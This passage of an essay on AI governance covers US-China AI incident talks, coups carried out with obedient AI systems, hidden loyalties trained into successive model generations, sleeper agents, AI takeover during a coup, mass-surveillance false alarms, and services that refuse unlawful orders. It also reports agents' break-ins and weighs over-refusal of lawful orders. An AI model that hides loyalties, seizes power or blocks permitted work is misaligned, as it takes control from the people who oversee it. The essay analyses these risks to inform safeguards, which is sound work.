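The United States and China took a first step towards this in September 2026, when President Xi visited Washington. They agreed to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue about AI's risks and benefits. The two governments' statements, quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are almost the same except for the name of the technology, which the White House calls "super intelligence". The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

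The channel could be useful in the kind of crisis that MAIM might cause. Researcher Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, said it was unclear how either government would assure the other that an incident like the summer's break-ins by OpenAI's agents wasn't a deliberate attack. A direct line would let a government offer that assurance, though the other side would still have to decide whether to believe it.

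Neither government has published a definition of an incident. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, said that both countries would first have to make their own AI companies report serious incidents, and then agree on when to notify each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental AI attack that shut down a hospital. These arrangements would not require either side to reveal a secret research project.

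Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Afterwards, the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also quotes the Chinese state news agency's less specific account, in which Xi says the two countries should work together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. Trump announced "joint guardrails" the next day, but KJZZ reports that he gave no details of what they would be or when they would apply.

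Chan considers an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks one reason is that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, VOA reports. The United States then has an advantage to protect, and China doesn't want to be held in second place. McGuire still thinks talks could build some confidence and help both governments understand the risks.

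So far, nothing the two governments have announced limits how capable either side's AI may become. The new American chip restrictions took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting.

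## Who controls the security services

The talks between Washington and Beijing cover what the two governments might do to each other, but strong defences also give a government power over its own people. A service that can find any hidden weapon can probably find a dissident in hiding, and one that can stop any attack can stop an uprising.

### A dilemma about access

The early critic who imagined a secret advance in hardware also expected services to concentrate power within each country. A complete set of services can attempt anything its user asks for, so no society could safely let everyone use all of it. Some people will have wider permissions than others, and only a few will have the widest. The critic feared that nobody could remove these few from power without their consent, and that they could rule indefinitely if their services also kept them alive.

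The alternative is to give many people full access and watch all of them, everywhere, in case one prepares an attack disguised as something harmless. But somebody has to run the surveillance, so a society that chose wide access to avoid rule by a few would still have to trust the small group that runs it.

Access is rarely all or nothing. OpenAI and Anthropic already give different customers different levels of access to their cyber models. A country could likewise give hospitals strong medical services and banks strong security services without giving either one access to every service. This makes the dilemma less stark, but somebody still sets the levels, and the developer has access to all of them. *Keep The Future Human*, an essay that recommends building "Tool AI" instead of AGI, accepts that concentration of power is "a real concern" on that path too.

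### What "impartial" could mean

Drexler wants security services to be impartial, but he doesn't define the word. It could mean that a service applies the same rules to everyone, stopping a bomber whether the bomber supports or opposes the government. Software might do this more consistently than police officers, who have friends and political opinions.

Even fair rules can favour whoever is in power. A service that blocked all use of physical force would stop a general from seizing the capital, but it would also stop citizens from forcing out a president who had cancelled elections. Somebody also has to decide what counts as force, and a government might include a strike at a power station.

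Impartiality could also mean that no single party can redirect the service. This meaning is more useful because every service has a principal, and no rule stays fair if one person can rewrite it. The service would need several principals who don't fully trust each other and must all agree to any change. Two rival states that ran a defence system together might come close to this in their dealings with each other, but their citizens would gain much less if the governments agreed to ignore what each did at home.

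Drexler suggests having diverse AI systems compete with and check each other, so that nobody has to trust any one of them. This is a sensible protection against a faulty or deceptive system, but it offers little against a principal who directs both the system and its checkers.

So impartial services could escape the dilemma only if people outside them divided up the control and kept it divided.

### When nobody can refuse an order

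On the night of 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the parliament. Many of the soldiers moved slowly, and some commanders didn't carry out orders to drag legislators from the building. Within three hours, 190 legislators had entered and voted to end martial law. When the Constitutional Court removed Yoon from office the following April, it credited the vote partly to citizens who resisted and to the passive conduct of soldiers and police.

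Obedient services would remove this check. Suppose a coup needs 100 military units, each commander independently has a 5% chance of refusing, and a single refusal stops it. The chance that all 100 obey is 0.95^100, or about 0.6%. If 100 copies of one AI system with the same 5% chance of refusing replaced the commanders, the copies would all refuse or all obey, so the coup would have a 95% chance of going ahead. The true difference would be smaller, because real commanders influence each other and real coups can survive some refusals, but using identical machines would still remove the protection that comes from many people making up their own minds.

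In *AI-Enabled Coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) examine the danger of a coup carried out with AI systems that surpass the best human experts at skills such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. They think heads of state, military officials and the leaders of advanced AI projects are the most likely to attempt one, and that it could happen even in an established democracy.

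One way for a leader to concentrate power is to make AI systems loyal to him alone. Even dictators now depend on soldiers, civil servants and workers, which spreads power through society. An army might rush to replace soldiers with autonomous weapons because its rivals are doing so, and a head of state might then push for those weapons to put his commands above the law. Loyal systems in the civil service could help him with surveillance, censorship and propaganda. Strikes and civil disobedience would lose much of their force, since machines could do the strikers' work. He could eventually replace even the supporters who had helped him.

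Autonomous weapons are agents, but bounded AI services could do much of the other work involved in seizing power, such as identifying opponents, writing propaganda and finding weaknesses in a constitution, because each of these tasks has a definite result.

Loyalty can also be secret. The head of an AI company who has replaced most employees with loyal AI systems could order those systems to build a hidden loyalty into the next generation. That generation would pass it on to its successors, and the army would eventually buy one of them. Davidson and colleagues note that researchers have already demonstrated AI "sleeper agents", which hide their true goals until they can act on them. This shows that concealment is possible, but not that anyone has tried it in a real product. If somebody did, the services model would fail because the service would obey a principal its buyer didn't know about.

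A small group could also gain exclusive access to the strongest capabilities. Few organisations develop advanced AI, and rising costs or government centralisation could reduce their number. A chief executive or an official might then restrict the best systems to a handful of people, citing security as the reason. Those people could design weapons without employing anyone who might warn the public. They might need to control only part of the armed forces, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions that kept the rest from intervening.

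The plan for defensive services makes exclusive access more likely, because the secrecy that keeps powerful services from terrorists also keeps them from parliaments and courts.

### Safeguards and objections

Davidson and colleagues want developers to set rules against helping with coups, write those rules into contracts with governments, and train their AI systems to follow them. They also recommend audits for hidden loyalties, monitoring of how AI systems behave inside the company, and security that stops insiders from tampering with training. They say developers should share strong capabilities with several independent bodies so that no small group has sole access. They also say governments should buy military AI from more than one supplier, prevent any one person from directing enough of it to stage a coup, and avoid a single national AI project unless other dangers make it necessary.

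They admit that a powerful leader could remove many of these safeguards on the way to seizing power. Some would be harder to remove because no single party controls them, such as limits that a company builds into the systems it supplies to a government. They also think some leaders would consider a coup only if an easy opportunity appeared. Since nobody can be sure of ending up in charge, even powerful people have reason to support safeguards early.

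In the online discussion of the report's summary, one reader feared that leaders who believed the warning would put their own allies in charge of AI companies, and might speed up the race with China. Another replied that only one small group can win such a contest and that allies often turn on each other, so it is safer to join with everyone else to prevent a coup. The first reader agreed, but noted that some leaders don't seem to see this. The Cold War superpowers, for example, kept supporting foreign dictators whose loyalty was very doubtful.

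Another reader was just as afraid of hackers. An intruder who impersonated a trusted official or secretly altered the training code could gain the same control as an insider. Limiting access to a small, honest group would not help if its computers were easy to break into, so this danger also depends on cyber defence.

One objection was that a coup might prevent something worse. Suppose that rule by one person would destroy 10% of the future's value and a takeover by AI would destroy all of it. A coup that ended the reckless race to build AI would then reduce the expected loss if the chance of an AI takeover without the coup was above 10%. The reply was that a person who attempts a coup has to trust AI with most of the work, because most people oppose the coup. An AI system that could seize power for itself would have an excellent opportunity to do so. If it hands power to the coup's leader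 instead, people probably had it under good control already. If the chance of an AI takeover in such cases was only 2%, the coup would have destroyed 10% of the future's value to avoid an expected loss of 2%.

The objection is even weaker in a world of services without goals, because there is much less danger of an AI takeover for the coup to prevent.

### What the surveillance would have to observe

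In the four-step defence proposal, surveillance has to establish the most that "potentially untrustworthy actors" could physically do. Drexler doesn't say who these actors are. Nobody can predict everyone who might become dangerous, so the surveillance has to cover anyone with the relevant equipment. If generals and company heads might attempt a coup, it has to cover the defenders as well.

Monitoring large weapons need not intrude much on private life, since inspectors can learn a lot from satellite pictures and trade records. But the equipment for biological weapons or hacking may fit in a small laboratory or a laptop. An ordinary laboratory might already be capable of alarming things, so defenders would also want to know what its staff were actually doing, which can mean examining their purchases, messages and movements.

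Garfinkel writes in *The future of surveillance* that catching people who planned to use a weapon like Bostrom's easily made nuclear bomb would probably take very pervasive surveillance.

Limiting capability therefore protects privacy best when dangerous capability is rare. When it is common, defenders have to look for dangerous people, which is much harder.

### Rare attackers and false alarms

A hypothetical country has 100 million adults, 100 of whom are planning an attack that could kill thousands. An AI service examines everyone's records. It flags 99% of the attackers and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else.

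It flags 99 attackers and about 100,000 harmless people, so only about one flagged person in a thousand is an attacker.

The general formula for the chance that a flagged person is an attacker is

*sb* / (*sb* + *f*(1 − *b*))

where *b* is the share of the population who are attackers, *s* is the share of attackers whom the service flags, and *f* is the share of harmless people whom it flags. When attackers are rare, that chance reaches one half only if *f* is about as small as *sb*, which here means roughly one mistake per million harmless people.

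| Share of harmless people wrongly flagged | Harmless people flagged | Attackers flagged | Chance that a flagged person is an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000,000 | 99 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100,000 | 99 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | 99 | 1 in 11 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 100 | 99 | 1 in 2 |

A further test can help a great deal. If the service in the second row applies another, equally accurate test to everyone it has flagged, and the two tests make independent mistakes, about 100 harmless people and 98 of the 100 attackers remain flagged. The mistakes probably won't be independent, though. For example, both tests might flag a novelist because she is researching a book about terrorism.

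Repeated checks bring more harmless people under suspicion. If the service checks everyone once a month and its errors are independent each time, a false alarm rate of 0.1% per check means that about 1.2 million harmless people are flagged at least once over a year.

How much harm this does depends on what happens next. If the police arrested everyone on the first list, the country would be a police state, but if software rechecked the list and deleted the mistakes before any official saw them, most people would never notice. Today a government can investigate only as many suspects as it has officers for. AI services could investigate all 100,000, which would be useful for clearing suspects but dangerous if the government wanted to control them.

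A long list of people flagged by mistake also makes abuse easier to hide. An official who added 1,000 political opponents to a list of 100,000 harmless people would make it only 1% longer, and the lack of evidence against them wouldn't look odd, because there would be good evidence against almost no one on the list.

### Answering one question without revealing the rest

Structured transparency, which Drexler proposes for checks between rival states, could also limit what a government learns about its own citizens. In *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (2020), Trask, Bluemke and colleagues judge a system by how well it enforces agreed rules about who may know what, when, and what they may do with it. One of their examples is a bomb-sniffing dog, which can indicate that a bag is safe without revealing its contents.

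Ordinary records usually reveal more than is needed. Someone who shows a driving licence to prove their age also reveals their name and address. Once somebody has a copy of the data, it is hard to control what they do with it. A society can appoint an overseer, but an overseer who sees all the data could also misuse it.

Cryptography offers a way round some of these problems. Suppose an inspector is allowed to learn whether a workshop has bought motors for more than 500 drones, but not how many each supplier sold. Three suppliers sold it motors for 180, 250 and 120 drones. Each supplier splits its figure into three random-looking numbers that add up to that figure, and sends one to each of three computers run by separate organisations.

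| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 | Real figure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier A | 700 | −900 | 380 | 180 |
| Supplier B | −300 | 450 | 100 | 250 |
| Supplier C | 50 | 800 | −730 | 120 |
| Total | 450 | 350 | −250 | 550 |

Each computer adds up its own column and releases only the total. The three totals add up to 550, so the workshop is over the limit, yet no computer has held a real sales figure and no supplier has learned another supplier's figure. With further steps, the computers could hide the 550 too and release only a "yes". This is a simple case of secure multi-party computation.

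Trask and colleagues divide structured transparency into five parts, and the drone example needs all of them. Input privacy means hiding the sales figures from the computers. Output privacy means preventing the inspector from working out the hidden data from the answers. An inspector who could keep changing the limit could find any number from 0 to 1,023 with ten yes-or-no questions. Input verification guards against a supplier entering 18 instead of 180, for instance by requiring a signed sales record. Output verification shows that the computers did the agreed calculation. Flow governance determines who may change the rules, so nobody can quietly replace the question about motors with one about political donations.

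In an essay, Drexler sketches how AI systems might detect plans for hijackings, bombs or bioterrorism. The systems would run inside a sealed computing environment, with access to extensive data. They could follow any clue but report only specific signs of a threat. Human investigators could ask a limited number of questions about a particular case. Strong evidence would give them access to more information, much as a subpoena does, and overseers could withdraw permission if anyone abused it.

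This would make mistakes less harmful, though it would not make the AI's judgement more accurate. In the example with 100 million adults, the second test could run inside the sealed environment, so officials would see about 200 names instead of 100,000.

If somebody opened the sealed system, it would also be the most complete surveillance tool ever built. Everyone's privacy would depend on the system's security and on the people who held the keys. Trask and colleagues call their tools "morally agnostic" and warn that a malevolent actor could learn from people's online activity under perfect encryption and still use the results to manipulate them.

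### What exists so far

Several parts of structured transparency already work. Messaging companies deliver encrypted messages they can't read. The US Census Bureau added carefully measured random errors to its 2020 results, a method called differential privacy, which limits what anyone can infer about a particular person. Employers in Boston used secure multi-party computation to measure the city's pay gap between men and women without showing anyone their payrolls. During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union allowed each other limited inspections of their missile sites, which Drexler counts as an early form of structured transparency between hostile states.

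These systems mostly carry messages, add up numbers or answer questions that people fixed in advance. Drexler's threat detector would have to interpret what people say and do, and proving that an AI system has judged a person fairly is much harder than proving that a computer has added correctly. In 2020, Trask and colleagues thought the field still lacked the general-purpose software it needed for widespread use. Some methods required heavy computation even for simple tasks, and others required computers to exchange a large number of messages. Four years later, Drexler still listed complexity, reliability and trust as challenges that grow with the system's size.

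Proposals for AI itself are at an early stage too. *Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) suggests using similar tools to let outsiders scrutinise and audit AI systems. *Defense-favoured coordination* describes secure AI intermediaries that rivals could trust with sensitive information, but presents its ideas as design sketches.

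### Services that refuse

If obedient services make coups easier, one response is to have them refuse when their principals order them to take part in one. But part of the appeal of services was that they have no aims of their own, and an early critic thought that disobedience would suggest an agent behind it.

Some refusals don't require an agent. A cash machine, for example, won't pay out more than the daily limit. A separate checking service could compare each order with a list of forbidden ones, a bounded task much like that of the guardrail Bengio and colleagues propose.

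Difficult cases need far more judgement. An order to surround a parliament might protect it from a mob or stop it from voting. To tell the difference, a service would have to understand the constitution, the day's events and perhaps the commander's motives. It would also have to resist people with real authority who tried to persuade it that an unlawful order was lawful.

Participants in the discussion of *AI-Enabled Coups* disagreed about whether AI systems should have values of their own. One wanted systems that have some notion of a good purpose and would resist being used for a bad one. But this participant conceded that training more capable systems to resist increasingly means giving them values, which becomes unsafe without better ways to teach those values. Another worried that nobody could change the values if they turned out badly, whereas people can still correct a system that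 follows instructions.

If a service refuses an order and then only stops, people have to do the work themselves or give up, and the decision stays with them. In Seoul, it was enough for soldiers to hold back. A service that also locked the generals out of their command system and organised resistance would be pursuing its own outcome over time, which would make it an agent. Stopping after a refusal gives much of the protection with less of the risk that comes from agency.

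False alarms are a problem here as well. Suppose an army gives a million lawful orders for each unlawful one. A service that wrongly refused one lawful order in a thousand would block 1,000 lawful orders for each unlawful one it stopped. Nielsen doubts that armed forces will accept systems that withhold knowledge from them, and they would have better reason to reject a system that blocks lawful orders.

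A leader could also look for a "helpful-only" model, which follows any request. AI developers make these models partly to test what their systems can do. A participant asked why developers needed them at all, and was told that they could plausibly manage without them by adapting a model for a particular test and deleting it afterwards.

An AI service that always follows its rules about what to refuse can still do harm if the rules are bad. The same mechanism that stops a service from helping to attack the constitution could stop it from helping anyone oppose the president, so someone independent has to check which rule the developer installed.

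### Divided control, audits and laws

Dividing control of a security service among several people makes it harder for one person to change the rules, but who chooses those people matters more than how many there are. Suppose five people hold keys to the service, and any three can open it. If each independently has a 10% chance of giving in to an illegal demand, the chance that at least three give in is about 0.9%. If one leader appointed all five and they tend to give in together, the chance could be close to 10%.

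A further step would be to divide the services themselves, so that one organisation might run the surveillance and another the interceptors, while a court might have to approve any change to the rules. Each could then stop the others from acting alone. But this also slows the defence down, and any one of them could block a response that the country badly needed, so the arrangement is better suited to setting policy than to reacting to a missile.

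Neither divided control nor a rule about refusals would reveal a secret loyalty, so outside auditors are also necessary. Their main difficulty is that the developer may have much better AI than they do. Davidson and colleagues expect secret loyalties to be especially hard to detect if an AI project has much better technology than its overseers. Auditors therefore need access to the training process and to services about as strong as the ones they examine.

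Employees can report what auditors miss. *Radical Optionality*, a set of policy proposals for governments, recommends secure channels and legal protection for staff at AI companies who disclose dangers to public safety or national security. These protections would be most useful early on, because a project that has replaced its researchers with AI has few people left to report anything.

Existing checks are modest. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord on advanced AI. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. He called it "morally binding", but NDTV Profit reports that it is voluntary and that no court can enforce it. Even if every company keeps its word, the accord will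 be a weaker check on a president than on the companies, because the president chooses the overseer.

Laws can require audits, and some of the first cover much narrower risks. Since 2023, New York City has required employers that use certain automated hiring tools to get an annual independent bias audit and publish a summary. In *Null Compliance*, Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers in 2024 and found published audits from only 18. The law leaves employers much freedom to decide whether it applies to them, so the researchers couldn't tell how many of the others had broken it. An audit law for security services would need a much clearer scope, or a government could decide that its own systems fell outside it. The European Union's Digital Services Act is clearer about whom it covers, and makes the largest online platforms pay for an independent audit at least once a year.

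California's law on the most advanced AI has been in force since January 2026. It requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks, and it protects employees who report those risks. New York's law on the most advanced AI, the RAISE Act, takes effect on 1 January 2027.

These laws mainly regulate companies. The European Union's AI Act, the broadest law on AI so far, exempts systems that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security. Many of the security services Drexler has in mind would be exempt.
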